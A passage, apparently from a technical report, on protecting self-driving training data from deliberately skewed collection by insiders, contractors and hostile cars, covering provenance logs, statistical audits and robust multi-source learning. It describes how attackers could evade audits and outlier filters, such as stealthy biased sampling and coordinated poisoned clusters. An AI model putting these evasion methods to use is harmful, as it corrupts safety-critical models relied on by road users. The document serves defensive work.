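Cars also lose data without any tampering, and a chain that links each record only to the previous one breaks at every loss. *Proof of Authenticity of General IoT Information with Tamper-Evident Sensors and Blockchain* (Saito, 2025) addresses this by also linking each record to another several steps back. With a link three steps back, auditors can still verify the surrounding records after two consecutive losses. In simulations with 10,000 readings and random losses of up to half of them, longer links helped up to about ten steps, with little gain beyond that. Saito also points out that a compromised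 sensor could produce valid signatures for false readings.

An attacker can hide deliberate deletions among accidental losses. If 1% of the contractor's 10,000 clips disappear at random, auditors should expect about 100 gaps, give or take ten or twenty. They would notice if all 150 clips of wheelchair users at night were deleted, but probably not if only ten were. The times and places of the gaps might still expose the contractor, since random faults shouldn't cluster at city crossings after dark.

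Gaps can also appear after delivery, so the car and the company should each keep a list of what the car sent. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, Tesla said it could not find data about the crash. FlowingData's *hacker accesses crash data against tesla in 243m ruling* (2025), citing the Washington Post, reports that a hacker working with the plaintiffs examined a copy of the car's Autopilot computer and found confirmation that Tesla had received the data within moments of the collision. The case shows the value of a second list that the company doesn't control. It doesn't establish that anyone hid the data deliberately, since a Tesla engineer could not explain how the data was deleted or moved, according to Bolado (2025) in *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial*.

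**Drive logs** cover trips that produced no clips. A recorder that is switched off leaves no gap in the clip numbers, because it never assigns any. In a similar French case, described in trans.info's *This lorry drove 634 km while tachograph showed only 301*, a driver used a remote control to hide driving time, and officers noticed that the recorded distance was 333 kilometres short. A fleet could compare the distance covered by its recordings and drive logs with each car's odometer. European tachographs also log power cuts longer than a fifth of a second and long periods without a satellite position. None of these checks can show what the car passed while the recorder was off.

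**Logs of rejected clips** are the main protection against an insider who controls selection. For example, *BATON* (2026), a driving dataset from volunteers' dashcams, has 204.9 hours in its full collection and 162.1 in the fixed subset used for research. The subset includes only drives that passed checks for complete signals, readable video and minimum length. Because new drives also keep arriving, readers can't tell from the totals how many of the other 42.8 hours failed a check, but they could tell from a log that gave a reason for each rejection.

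Spot checks of rejected clips can easily miss a small omission. Suppose the fictional fleet's rules rejected 200,000 clips, and an insider had 150 clips of wheelchair users at night marked as unusable. A random sample of 1,000 rejects would miss all 150 of them 47% of the time. It would be better to rescan every reject with a detector the insider doesn't control, or to have people review all rejected night clips that contain a person. If the cars discard recordings before upload, the log has to start in the car to include them.

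**Routes committed in advance** reveal trips that didn't happen as planned. Before the drives, the planner writes the hash of the route list to the public log, so nobody can later change the plan to match what the cars did. A driver can still detour, sometimes for a good reason such as roadworks, and the position record shows the detour but not the motive. A driver can also follow the route exactly but start two hours late, when the pavements are empty. If the planner is the attacker, the committed plan may avoid the streets around a rehabilitation hospital.

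Assigning routes at random prevents drivers and contractors from choosing their own. If the fictional company drew lots for the city-centre night shifts among all 250 cars, the contractor would get about a tenth of them and record about 20 of the 200 clips of wheelchair users at night, rather than 150. If the contractor withheld all 20, the dataset would still have 180 instead of 50. Random assignment also makes statistical comparisons between sources fairer, since no driver chose an easier route.

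An insider could repeat the draw until the result suited them, so the planner should first commit to the list of streets and hours, then use a random number that nobody could have known when the list was fixed, such as the result of a later public lottery. Drivers may cancel routes they dislike, so the company should count a cancelled trip against its assigned route instead of discarding it. Volunteers are harder to direct. Map Happenings (2025) describes how the Hivemapper network offers extra pay for driving in particular places, but drivers still choose whether to accept.

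### What it costs, and whom it exposes

Provenance records are small. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a proposal for authenticating photographs, needs about 411 bytes for each image. At one record per clip, the fictional fleet would need about 41 megabytes. Even a record for every frame, at 20 frames a second in 20-second clips, would take about 16 gigabytes.

Hardware and computing cost more. Hivemapper's *modern cars could be building a better map* gives a price of around $500 for the company's dashcam, so a second, independent recorder in each of the contractor's 25 cars would cost about $12,500. The prototype by Spoczynski and colleagues lengthened training by less than 8%, which would add at most 19 hours to a ten-day run, but nobody knows whether that figure would hold for a large driving model. A company that can't afford everything should probably start with the logs of selection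 rules and rejected clips. These logs require no new equipment in the cars and address the insider, who ranked first in the threat model.

Several parts of this chain are in use. Tachographs record drivers and positions across Europe, and Bee Maps reports that Volkswagen's robotaxi programme in Hamburg uses its map data. ONVIF (2025), a standards body for security cameras, describes signatures embedded in video that reveal altered frames. *VehiclePassport* (2025) proposes chained hashes to stop insiders from editing vehicle records afterwards. But nobody seems to have published a test of a complete chain from a car's camera to a training run, let alone one that measures how much skew the chain would catch.

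Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than money. A record that lets an auditor check where a car was also reveals where its driver was. *Europe makes tachographs mandatory for cross-border vans* (newmobility.news, 2026) calls the newest tachograph, which uses cryptographically verified satellite positions and automatically registers border crossings, a "surveillance node". People outside the car have even less say. There may be only one wheelchair user who regularly crosses Mill Street at a quarter to ten, so the rare clips that most need protection are also among the easiest to link to a person.

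Removing personal details makes the audit harder. Bee Maps gives contributors random usernames and blurs faces, number plates, cars and bodies before upload. A signature on the original image no longer matches after blurring, so the device has to sign the blurred image too and record the link between the two versions. Blurring whole bodies would also damage a dataset meant to teach a car to recognise pedestrians.

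Hashing the position does not hide it well, because a city of 100 square kilometres contains only 100 million one-metre squares, and a computer can hash them all and look for a match. *The Birthmark Standard* prevents this by mixing a secret key into the hashes of time, place and owner. But neighbouring positions still produce unrelated hashes, so an auditor can't use them to tell whether two cars were on the same street.

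*VehiclePassport* suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. Its example is a driver who proves good driving to an insurer without disclosing any routes. In principle, the same method could prove that a car followed its assigned route. It would be less useful for finding an unexpected pattern, because somebody has to decide in advance which statement to prove.

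A workable compromise is to let auditors see coarse details, such as the hour, the district and a stable pseudonym for each driver, while another department holds the exact positions and names and releases them only when a check fails. The append-only log should contain only keyed hashes, so that the company can delete a recording and the key when the law requires it. The NSA and partner agencies accept that old material may need to be deleted even from an append-only database. After a deletion, the log would still show that clip 212 existed and who deleted it, but nobody could check whether it contained a wheelchair user.

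## Auditing the distribution of the collected data

A distribution audit compares the frequencies and combinations in the dataset with those in a reference distribution. The defender needs one because provenance records can show that a genuine camera recorded a clip on Mill Street at 21:42, but not whether the dataset contains enough clips like it. The auditor first divides the operational design domain into categories and chooses a reference that the suspect could not have influenced. The auditor then tests single frequencies, combinations, and image embeddings, which can reveal differences that the categories miss. This involves hundreds of tests, so the auditor also has to correct for false alarms.

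Nobody seems to have published a test of distribution audits on deliberately skewed driving data. Most of the methods come from safety engineering for cars and aircraft, where gaps in the data are accidental. The experiments on evading audits used loan applications, court records and text.

### Completeness, representativeness and independence

The main standard is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Abbaspour and colleagues list nine dataset properties from it, three of which relate directly to skewed collection.

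A dataset is complete if it contains every required element, including the metadata, and covers the whole input space and its safety-critical scenarios. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of an incomplete dataset with only a few images of obstacles close to the car. Representativeness concerns proportions. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) quotes the standard's definition that the distribution of the data corresponds to the environment and "is free of biases". Datasets, such as the training and test sets, are independent if no information leaks between them through shared sources or collection methods. Splitting consecutive frames of one video between the two sets violates independence, and so does recording both sets on the same streets in the same weather.

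A dataset can have one of these properties without the others. In the fictional fleet, cutting the clips of wheelchair users at night from 200 to 50 makes the dataset less representative but leaves some clips in every category. Removing all 200 makes it incomplete, although the other 99.8% of the data is as representative as before. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference between properties in simulated aircraft encounters. The recorded differences in altitude spanned 93% of the permitted range, but they were bunched so tightly around zero that the data failed one of two tests of representativeness.

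ISO considers AI in cars too varied for detailed requirements, so developers have to set the numbers themselves. Abbaspour and colleagues give examples with clear pass and fail conditions. One requires at least 10,000 images, all of them annotated, so a dataset of 11,000 images with 9,500 annotated would fail. Requirements like this catch careless work, but a skewed dataset can meet them easily. The fictional company would need more specific ones:

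| Property | Requirement that a skewed dataset could meet | Requirement that is harder to meet |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | At least 30,000 night clips | At least 150 clips of wheelchair users at night, with no more than 10 from any one crossing |
| Representativeness | 20% of all clips contain a pedestrian | The share of night clips with a pedestrian is within two percentage points of the reference |
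| Independence | No clip is in both the training set and the test set | No street or contractor is in both sets |

### Turning the operational design domain into categories

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) applies the standard to a detector of road signs. Six features describe the conditions: rain, fog and glare with four levels each, and ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs with three each. The data must include every viable combination of these levels. There are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations in total. Covering all of them for each of the 43 kinds of sign in the example would take at least 74,304 images, but the dataset had about 52,000. Some combinations don't occur in reality, but many of the others would have few images or none.

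Hawkins also requires equal numbers of each sign. Signs warning of particular kinds of wildlife were scarce, so the example merges them into one class. This is reasonable for those signs, but merging categories can also hide a gap. If an auditor counts wheelchair users as pedestrians, losing all 200 of their night clips changes the pedestrian total by only 1%. The people who set the selection rules should therefore not choose the audit's categories. Hawkins applies the same principle to the final test data, which come from people who took no part in development.

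A dataset is deliberately unrepresentative if engineers include equal numbers of each road sign or favour rare events. The auditor therefore needs to compare the raw recordings with the reference, which can expose skew by drivers and contractors. The auditor also needs to compare the selected dataset with what the logged selection rules should have produced from those recordings. If wheelchair users appear at the expected rate in the raw recordings but not in the selected clips, the auditor should examine the selection stage.

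### Choosing a reference

Stefani and colleagues recommend that engineers base the reference distribution on real-world data, simulations, a physically reasonable assumption such as a bell curve, or expert knowledge, in that order of preference. If none of these is available, engineers mark the category as undefined. They also record the source and why they chose it. The procedure assumes that errors are unintentional, so a security audit must also check who could have influenced each source.

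| Reference | Strength | Weakness | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public traffic, weather and accident statistics | Covers whole regions | Rarely counts wheelchair users or other rare road users | Hardly anyone at the company or its contractors |
| Trusted fleet | Records everything the cameras can see | Has its own habits of route and time | The staff who run it |
| Randomly routed drives | Gives every listed street and hour a known chance of selection | Expensive, so the counts are small | Whoever draws up the list |
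| Earlier data | Large and already paid for | Differs by season and city, and may already be skewed | Anyone who had access at the time |

Public statistics are the hardest for a suspect to alter. *Creating a Framework for the Representativeness Assessment of Automated Driving Safety Assurance* (Hiller, Kalyagina and Eckstein, 2022) combines several outside sources to judge recorded driving data. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list these sources as OpenStreetMap, weather services, traffic counters and accident databases. Such sources can show that a contractor recorded too little rain, but they contain little information about who crosses the road in the rain.

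A trusted fleet can fill that gap, but its data can be skewed even when nobody has tampered with it. *Assessing Connected Vehicle Data Coverage on New Jersey Roadways* (2022) compared data from connected cars with counts from roadside sensors. The cars' data captured 2.55% of the traffic on interstate highways and 4.39% on minor arterial roads, so using it as a reference would overstate the traffic on minor arterials by about 70% relative to interstates.

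Randomly routed drives are the best reference for rare road users, but they are expensive. Suppose the company sends 25 trusted cars on random routes and gets 10,000 clips, of which 20 show wheelchair users at night. That rate predicts 200 in 100,000 clips, but the 20 could easily have been 15 or 25 by chance. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues account for this kind of uncertainty by reporting the distance between a dataset and its reference as a range, which narrows as the reference grows.

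Earlier data help auditors spot a sudden change but can't reveal an attack that began with the first recording. If no trusted reference exists, the auditor can only compare the sources with one another, and the strength of any guarantee depends on how many of them are honest.

### Testing single frequencies

The simplest test asks how far a count lies from its expected value, measured in standard deviations. For a rare category with independent clips, the standard deviation is about the square root of the expected count:

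z = (clips found − clips expected) / √(clips expected)

If the auditor expects 200 clips of wheelchair users at night and finds 100, z = −100 / 14.1 = −7.1. A shortfall this large would almost never occur by chance.

But clips are rarely independent. Twenty of them might show the same person at the same crossing over a few evenings, and if that person happens to move away, all 20 disappear together. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) gives a similar warning about a system for recognising signals, whose camera produces runs of nearly identical images. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that a set of related clips is worth. If each group has m clips and the correlation between them is ρ (rho), the auditor divides the number of clips by

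1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 clips per group and perfect correlation, 20 clips are worth one. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about two.

In the worst of these cases, the comparison shrinks from 100 clips against 200 to 5 observations against 10. Chance alone would produce five or fewer about 7% of the time, so the auditor could not rule it out. The table repeats the calculation for other shortfalls, taking the expected 200 as exact:

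| Clips found | z if every clip is independent | Observations if 20 clips are worth one | Probability of so few by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | −1.1 | 9.2 against 10 | About 0.46 |
| 100 | −7.1 | 5 against 10 | 0.07 |
| 50 | −10.6 | 2.5 against 10 | 0.003 to 0.01 |
| 0 | −14.1 | 0 against 10 | 0.00005 |

Twenty ordinary drivers could cause the fall to 184 by withholding their clips. An auditor would miss this fall with or without accounting for the correlation between clips, but it would do little harm. The fall to 100 matters more, because an auditor who ignores the correlation will be far too confident about it. Counting separate encounters instead of clips avoids having to estimate ρ, provided that the reference also counts encounters.

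An uncertain reference weakens the test further. If the expected count of 200 is estimated from 20 clips in the random drives, the z-score for a fall to 100 shrinks from −7.1 to about −2.9, even if the clips are independent. More clips from the suspect's cars would barely help, so the company would need more random drives.

Large datasets have the opposite problem for common categories, because tiny and harmless differences become statistically significant. The usual test for a whole set of categories adds up the squared differences:

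χ² = sum over all categories of (found − expected)² / expected

For the same percentage differences, χ² (chi-squared) grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Stefani and colleagues applied the test to a variable that was almost perfectly uniform by design, in 1.97 million rows of simulation data, and it still rejected the data. They recommend Cramér's V instead, which for this comparison is √(χ² / n), where n is the number of samples. It measures the size of a difference rather than the evidence for one. For the same variable, V was 0.0013, well below the 0.10 they rate as excellent.

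V can also miss the attack that matters most here. If an attacker replaces all 200 clips of wheelchair users at night with ordinary clips, χ² is about 200 and V is √(200 / 100,000) = 0.045, which is still rated "excellent". The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the other measure that Stefani and colleagues use, is about 0.013 and gets the same rating. Both values are low because the measures reflect how much of the dataset has changed, which is only 0.2%.

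Stefani and colleagues also require at least one sample in every category, and they suggest stricter limits where safety is at stake. The one-sample requirement would catch the complete omission of wheelchair users at night if they have their own category, but a single clip would satisfy it. A defender should use V for the dataset as a whole and test the count of each safety-critical category separately.

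### Testing combinations

Stefani and colleagues check single distributions before combinations, because collecting more data to correct a distribution also changes the combinations. A dataset can pass the first check and still fail the second. In the fictional fleet's swapped clips, the totals for night driving and for pedestrians both matched the reference exactly (z = 0), but there were only 600 night clips with pedestrians, where the reference predicted 6,000 (z = −70). Even if every 20 clips count as only one independent clip, z is still about −16, so anyone who tests a common combination is likely to detect that it has been skewed.

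Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues instead compare all the combinations at once. Their example has five attributes with two values each (weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed), which make 32 joint categories. Total variation distance, one of their two measures, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each category's share in the dataset and its share in the reference. For the swapped clips it is 0.108, so no group of categories differs in share by more than 10.8 percentage points. The method becomes impractical with many attributes, since ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 joint categories, with fewer than 100 clips each on average.

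The billboards from the simulator experiment make a good test case, because the pictures and the light colours look normal on their own. Suppose the fleet makes 300 separate passes at the poisoned lights:

| | Green | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Fish | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Each picture appears in a third of the 300 passes, and so does each colour. If pictures and colours were unrelated, every cell would contain about 33 passes. But χ² is 600, far above the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level, and Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, is exactly 1. Fifteen passes, five at each colour, would be enough for the auditor, because chance would match the pictures perfectly to the colours only about once in 126,000 tries. These have to be separate passes, not frames from a single wait at a red light.

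The test works only if a person or a model records what the billboards show. A label such as "traffic light, red" doesn't include the cat beside it, and no test can find an association with an attribute that isn't in the table. Paying annotators to describe every object by the road would be expensive, so the practical choice is a vision-language model that tags whatever it recognises. Its vocabulary then limits which associations the audit can find. If the model tags all three pictures as "billboard", the audit will miss the association.

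Richer tags also reveal many innocent associations, such as red traffic lights appearing with brake lights and pedestrians with crossings. The auditor should therefore check whether two tagged items appear together more often than they do in the reference data.

### Looking for differences that nobody listed

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an image or a clip, with similar scenes getting similar numbers. An auditor can compare embeddings to look for differences without specifying them in advance.

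Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, developed such a test at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company DiDi. They wanted to compare versions of a self-driving system fairly when each had driven in different conditions. Their method first computes an embedding of each driving scenario, then trains a classifier to guess which of two datasets a scenario came from. If the datasets are alike, the classifier does no better than a coin toss on scenarios it has not seen. Anything better is evidence of a difference. With equal numbers from each dataset, the best possible classifier has a direct link to the total variation distance:

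total variation distance = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)

A real classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, so the distance is at least as large as its true accuracy implies. On artificial data, the classifier scored 49.9% when the two datasets had the same distribution, 53.1% when they differed in one region and 64.9% when they differed widely. The last two figures imply distances of at least about 6% and 30%. Older tests also detected both differences. The new method adds a second stage that averages the classifier's predictions over each scenario's nearest neighbours and flags neighbourhoods where the average clearly favours one dataset. An auditor could then watch those clips to see what one dataset has and the other lacks.

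The test is impractical for detecting missing rare categories across a whole dataset. Omitting wheelchair users at night changes the distribution by 0.2%, so even the best possible classifier would reach only 50.1% accuracy, and the auditor would need nearly 680,000 independent test clips for that result to be statistically significant. If the auditor compares only night clips with people in them, the 200 missing clips make up one in 30 clips, the best possible accuracy rises to 51.7%, and about 2,400 test clips are enough. However, the auditor then has to know roughly where to look, which gives up part of the advantage of using embeddings.

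The choice of embedding also matters, because Lu and colleagues compute theirs from the movements of vehicles and the shape of the road, so a picture on a billboard would not affect it. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) uses the encoders of large general-purpose vision models to embed images. It builds a statistical model of the training images' embeddings and scores how well each new image fits. This method recognised unfamiliar inputs, such as fog or unexpected objects, better than existing methods did.

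Scoring images individually cannot reveal that a dataset contains too much of something ordinary, but it could help find omissions. An auditor could fit the statistical model to the collected dataset and score the images from the randomly routed drives. Low scores would point to scenes that the dataset lacks. This method would probably work better for a missing category than for one that the attacker had only made rarer, since the remaining examples would raise the scores of similar images.

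Embedding tests can also react to harmless differences. In a more extreme case, *Cross-Camera Cow Identification via Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026) compared the raw pixels of cattle photographs from different cameras and found that the distributions differed significantly for every pair of cameras. A contractor whose cars have a newer camera might fail such a test without skewing anything. The reference cars should carry the same cameras as the contractor's, and the auditor should first measure how much two honest sources differ, then investigate only larger differences.

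### Correcting for hundreds of tests

Testing ten yes-or-no attributes, their 45 pairs and their 120 triples takes 175 tests. At the usual 5% level, unpoisoned data would produce about nine false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a test raises an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.03%.

This affects the two main kinds of skew very differently. The association between pictures and colours is so strong that 21 separate passes would be enough to detect it, even with half a million tests of that kind. Shortfalls in rare categories are harder to detect. If the auditor expects ten independent encounters with wheelchair users at night, only a count of zero is unlikely enough to pass the corrected threshold, so the contractor who removed three quarters of the clips would escape detection.

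Collecting data for longer solves this. With twice as much data, the auditor expects 20 encounters and finds five, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 audits. If the auditor can't wait for more data, they can reserve a larger part of the 5% for a few dangerous categories, as long as they choose these before seeing the results. A looser correction, which limits the proportion of false alarms among all alarms, is also reasonable for a first screening, because an alarm then leads only to a closer look.

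### An attacker who knows the tests

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) studies how a dishonest organisation could pass an audit by choosing which records to publish. The organisation treats two groups of people unequally and releases a sample of its decisions as proof of fairness. Stealthily biased sampling means picking a sample that looks fair but is otherwise as close as possible to the full data.

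In a synthetic loan example, the real gap in approval rates between the groups was 20 percentage points, but the gap in the published sample was less than 10. The auditor compared the published sample with an independent, honest one. At the setting most favourable to the organisation, the tests raised an alarm about 5% of the time, as often as they would have for an honest sample. Tests on several features together were even worse at detecting the bias.

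An attacker who selects driving clips could use the same principle to keep every audited number close to its expected value. The result does not show that such a dataset would also harm a driving model, because Fukuchi and colleagues were trying to hide a bias that already existed. Their auditor also could not test the relationship that the organisation had manipulated, because the honest sample contained the applicants' incomes but not the decisions on their loans. An attacker has less room to skew the data if the reference includes the relevant attributes. A dataset in which pedestrians appear in 2% of night clips cannot pass an accurate test for 20%. The attacker has to move the skew to a combination of attributes that nobody tests, or keep it too small to detect.

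Larger samples make small skews easier to detect, and unpredictable tests make it harder for an attacker to find a combination that won't be tested. Suppose the auditor has time to test 30 of the 120 triples and draws them at random after each delivery. A skewed triple then has a 25% chance of being tested each time, and a 94% chance of being tested at least once over ten deliveries with the same skew. The audit team should also keep its reference clips and embedding network away from the people who set the selection rules.

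The attacker also needs spare clips to choose from. In the loan example, the organisation picked 200 records out of 1,000. A contractor who records 50,000 clips and delivers 10,000 has similar freedom to choose, but loses much of it if the cameras number every clip and the company can inspect those left out.

### Why removing outliers is no substitute

Many teams already run software that discards unusual training examples, but they may still need a separate audit because these filters can miss poisoned data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested such filters on text and image classifiers. Adding 3% poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% despite the filters. The poisoned examples were coordinated so that each one looked normal. For instance, a filter that removes examples far from their nearest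 neighbours will keep a tight cluster of poisoned examples, because they are one another's neighbours.

Koh and colleagues used invented examples, but clustering could also help an attacker who uses genuine ones. Suppose a contractor stages 30 clips of one wheelchair user at one crossing, while the other cars record single encounters on 20 different streets. The filter keeps the staged clips because they resemble one another, but it may discard the other 20 because they have no close neighbours.

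## Comparing data sources when some may be hostile

An outlier filter can keep 30 staged clips and discard 20 honest ones because it ignores who supplied them. Sorting the clips by source shows that one contractor supplied all 30 staged clips, while many cars supplied the 20 honest ones. Theorists have worked out how much protection this sorting can give when some sources are hostile, mostly through proofs, with some simulations. Related experiments on vehicle data use traffic-light images, vehicle paths or radio messages, but nobody seems to have tried these methods on a deliberately skewed driving dataset.

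### Why the source matters

In the fictional fleet, 20% of all clips contain a pedestrian, so an honest car with 400 clips should record about 80 clips with pedestrians. If the clips are independent and all the cars drive in similar places, the share of a car's clips that contain a pedestrian has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, so most honest cars will have shares between 16% and 24%.

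Suppose that attackers control 20 of the 250 cars (8%) and want to make pedestrians rarer in the data. They can't lower the fleet's overall pedestrian share much without making their cars stand out. If each hostile car delivers a pedestrian share of 16%, at the low end of normal, the overall share falls by only 0.32 percentage points. If the hostile cars deliver no data with pedestrians, the overall share falls by 1.6 points, but each of those cars is then ten standard deviations below the average.

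Pooling the clips before checking them removes this protection. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) proved that learning can succeed if fewer than half of the sources are hostile, but not if the learner merges their data first. On a task for which a perfect classifier exists, if 8% of sources are hostile, the worst attack on merged data gives an error rate above 1.1% at least one time in 20, however much data each source supplies.

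### How much skew can hide

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, asked how accurately anyone can estimate the true frequencies from such data. Let e be the fraction of hostile sources, k the number of independent samples from each source, and h the largest distance between an honest source's underlying frequencies and the true ones. With enough sources, the best achievable error is of the order of

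h + e / √k

The error here is the total variation distance between the estimated and true shares, so an error of 0.004 means that the share of any category or group of categories is off by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The second term follows from the pedestrian example. An honest source's share varies by about 1/√k by chance, so a hostile source can hide a shift of roughly that size. If a fraction e of the sources do this, the average moves by about e/√k. To prove that no method can do better, Qiao and Valiant constructed two different sets of true frequencies, each with its own hostile sources, that produce identical data overall. Collecting more data from each source helps tell them apart, but adding sources doesn't. Halving this part of the error takes four times as many independent clips from each car.

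For the fictional fleet, with h = 0 and constants ignored, the error is 0.08 / √400 = 0.004. That is small enough for the bulk of the data, but it is twice the frequency of wheelchair users at night, so the estimate could satisfy the guarantee and still miss that category entirely. If every 20 clips carry only as much information as one independent clip, k falls to 20 and the error rises to about 0.018, nine times the category's frequency.

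Twenty ordinary cars record only about 16 of the 200 clips of wheelchair users at night, so they could not erase the category by withholding theirs. But comparing the cars would not reveal the omission, because about 45% of honest cars would record no such clips.

### Filtering out hostile sources

Qiao and Valiant's main method is impractical because it estimates the frequency of every possible group of categories, and 32 categories form more than four billion groups. Their proof also covers only hostile fractions below one in 900, so it doesn't apply to a fleet of 250 cars if even one is hostile. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a fast method that works with up to 40% hostile sources, though its error is slightly larger.

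The algorithm first looks for a group of categories whose share varies more between sources than chance would explain. If each source supplies k samples and the group's overall share is p, chance produces a variance of p(1 − p)/k. If the 20 hostile cars deliver no pedestrians, the variance between cars is about nine times the variance expected from chance. An approximation method from optimisation theory finds a group whose excess variance is at least 56% of the largest, without checking every group.

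The algorithm then takes the median share across all sources as its estimate of the honest value. A source close to the median gets a corruption score of zero, and any other source gets its squared distance from the median. The algorithm deletes sources at random, with probability proportional to their scores, until the total score is low enough. Each deletion has at least a 95% chance of removing a hostile source. The algorithm then looks for another suspicious group, and when it finds none, it pools the remaining sources.

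In simulations with 1,000 samples per source and 40% of the sources hostile, the algorithm's error was close to that of an oracle that ignored the hostile sources. The proven guarantee is much weaker. With the constants from the proof, the fictional fleet's error could reach 0.46, and a car would score zero if its share were within 35 percentage points of the median. Jain and Orlitsky chose their experimental settings by simulation, and a defender would have to do the same.

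No choice of settings would make the algorithm good at finding small omissions. If the 20 cars withhold all their clips of wheelchair users at night, the variance between cars is only about 6% higher than chance predicts. Even with 250 honest cars, the measured variance would typically differ from that prediction by about 11%.

A carmaker ultimately wants a good model, and *A General Method for Robust Learning from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2020) extends the result from tables of frequencies to classifiers with two possible answers. After filtering, the best classifier for the remaining data makes more errors than the best possible one of its type, but the difference is again of order e/√k, apart from a logarithmic factor. More flexible classifiers require more sources, so 250 would probably be far too few for a neural network with millions of weights. The fast version of the method covers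 only classifiers that divide a number line into intervals.

Konstantinov and colleagues use a simpler filter, which accepts a source if it is close enough to at least half of the others. Two sources are close if no model of the chosen type would have very different error rates on them. This definition sensibly ignores differences that wouldn't affect the model, but checking every possible model is impractical for a neural network.

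### When honest cars differ

These comparisons work best when honest sources resemble one another, but cars in different cities record different scenes. If pedestrians appear in 30% of one honest car's clips and 10% of another's, h is at least 0.1, and the 0.004 from hostile cars is negligible by comparison.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, calculated how such differences reduce the number of hostile sources that training can withstand. In their setting, each source computes a gradient, the change to the model that its own data call for, and a server combines them. A number B measures how much the honest gradients differ from their average, relative to the size of that average. No method can guarantee a good result unless the hostile fraction is below

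1 / (2 + B²)

The limit is the usual one half when B is 0, but it falls to one in 11, or 9.1%, when B is 3. The contractor's 25 cars (10% of the fleet) would then exceed the limit. The 20 hostile cars would still be under it, but the smallest error any method could guarantee would be about seven times as high as with B = 0. Nobody seems to have measured B for a fleet of cars.

An unusual source may be either hostile or valuable. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) concludes that a server can't tell from a "weird" update alone whether it is an attack or reflects specialised data. "Byzantine" is the field's word for participants that may misbehave in any way. Qiao (2018), in *Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?*, gives a short proof of a related result. Suppose only two sources have seen a certain situation, and they label it differently. One of them is lying,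 but the other sources can't tell which because they have never seen the situation.

Qiao's dishonest source uses a false label. Skewed collection involves no false labels, but the frequencies in two sources' data can conflict in the same way. Suppose only two cars drive in a district at night, and one delivers 20 clips of wheelchair users while the other delivers none. The first driver may have staged the encounters, the second may have withheld clips, or the two may have driven on different streets.

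More data may not resolve this. Hanneke and Xu (2026) proved in *When More Data Doesn't Help* that, in general, no algorithm can work out from the data alone how best to combine honest sources of differing quality, even with unlimited data from each. Their proof requires the number of sources to grow exponentially with the data per source, so it doesn't directly apply to 250 cars with 400 clips each. Their advice to use outside information about which sources are cleaner or more relevant still seems right. According to *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning* (2020), just ranking the sources by how closely they match the target can be enough to combine them almost optimally. A company could base such a ranking on randomly routed drives by trusted cars.

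### Tests in federated learning

Most experiments on hostile sources come from federated learning, where cars send in model updates instead of recordings. Mia and Amini (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Secure Federated Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Applications*, divided images of real traffic lights among 20 simulated cars, five of them hostile. They tested 14 ways of combining the updates against seven attacks. Nine methods kept accuracy above 96% under every attack. Simple averaging scored 99.7% with no attack but 51.3% when the hostile cars planted a backdoor and magnified their updates.

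Two defences, FoolsGold and CONTRA, scored 51.2% with no attack, so they did as much damage as the worst attack did to simple averaging. Both rate cars by how similar their updates are. The cars had different mixes of images, which may have caused the low scores, though Mia and Amini did not isolate the cause. The nine good results are weak evidence about skewed collection, because the attacks used false labels or altered updates, and losing a rare category would barely change overall accuracy.

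Other work suggests that defences that look for outliers often penalise honest sources with unusual data. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that most guarantees assume honest updates cluster around one average, which rarely happens in practice. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) describes work by Touat and colleagues in which standard defences could filter out honest participants with rare data. *FedPCA* (2025) found that participants with rare data and participants with wrong labels both have unusually high errors during training. Giving such participants less weight protects the model from bad labels but also reduces what it learns from rare examples.

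A little trusted data can reduce this problem. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 trusted examples of each class to work out what an update from each class should look like, then rejects updates that are implausibly large or don't resemble any mixture of classes. On four standard benchmarks, none of them about driving, it improved accuracy under the worst attack by 3.9 to 30.1 percentage points over the best alternative. It rejected no more than 9.7% of the honest updates with high errors. But it would probably accept updates from a car that skews its collection, because those also come from a mixture of genuine classes, only in the wrong proportions.

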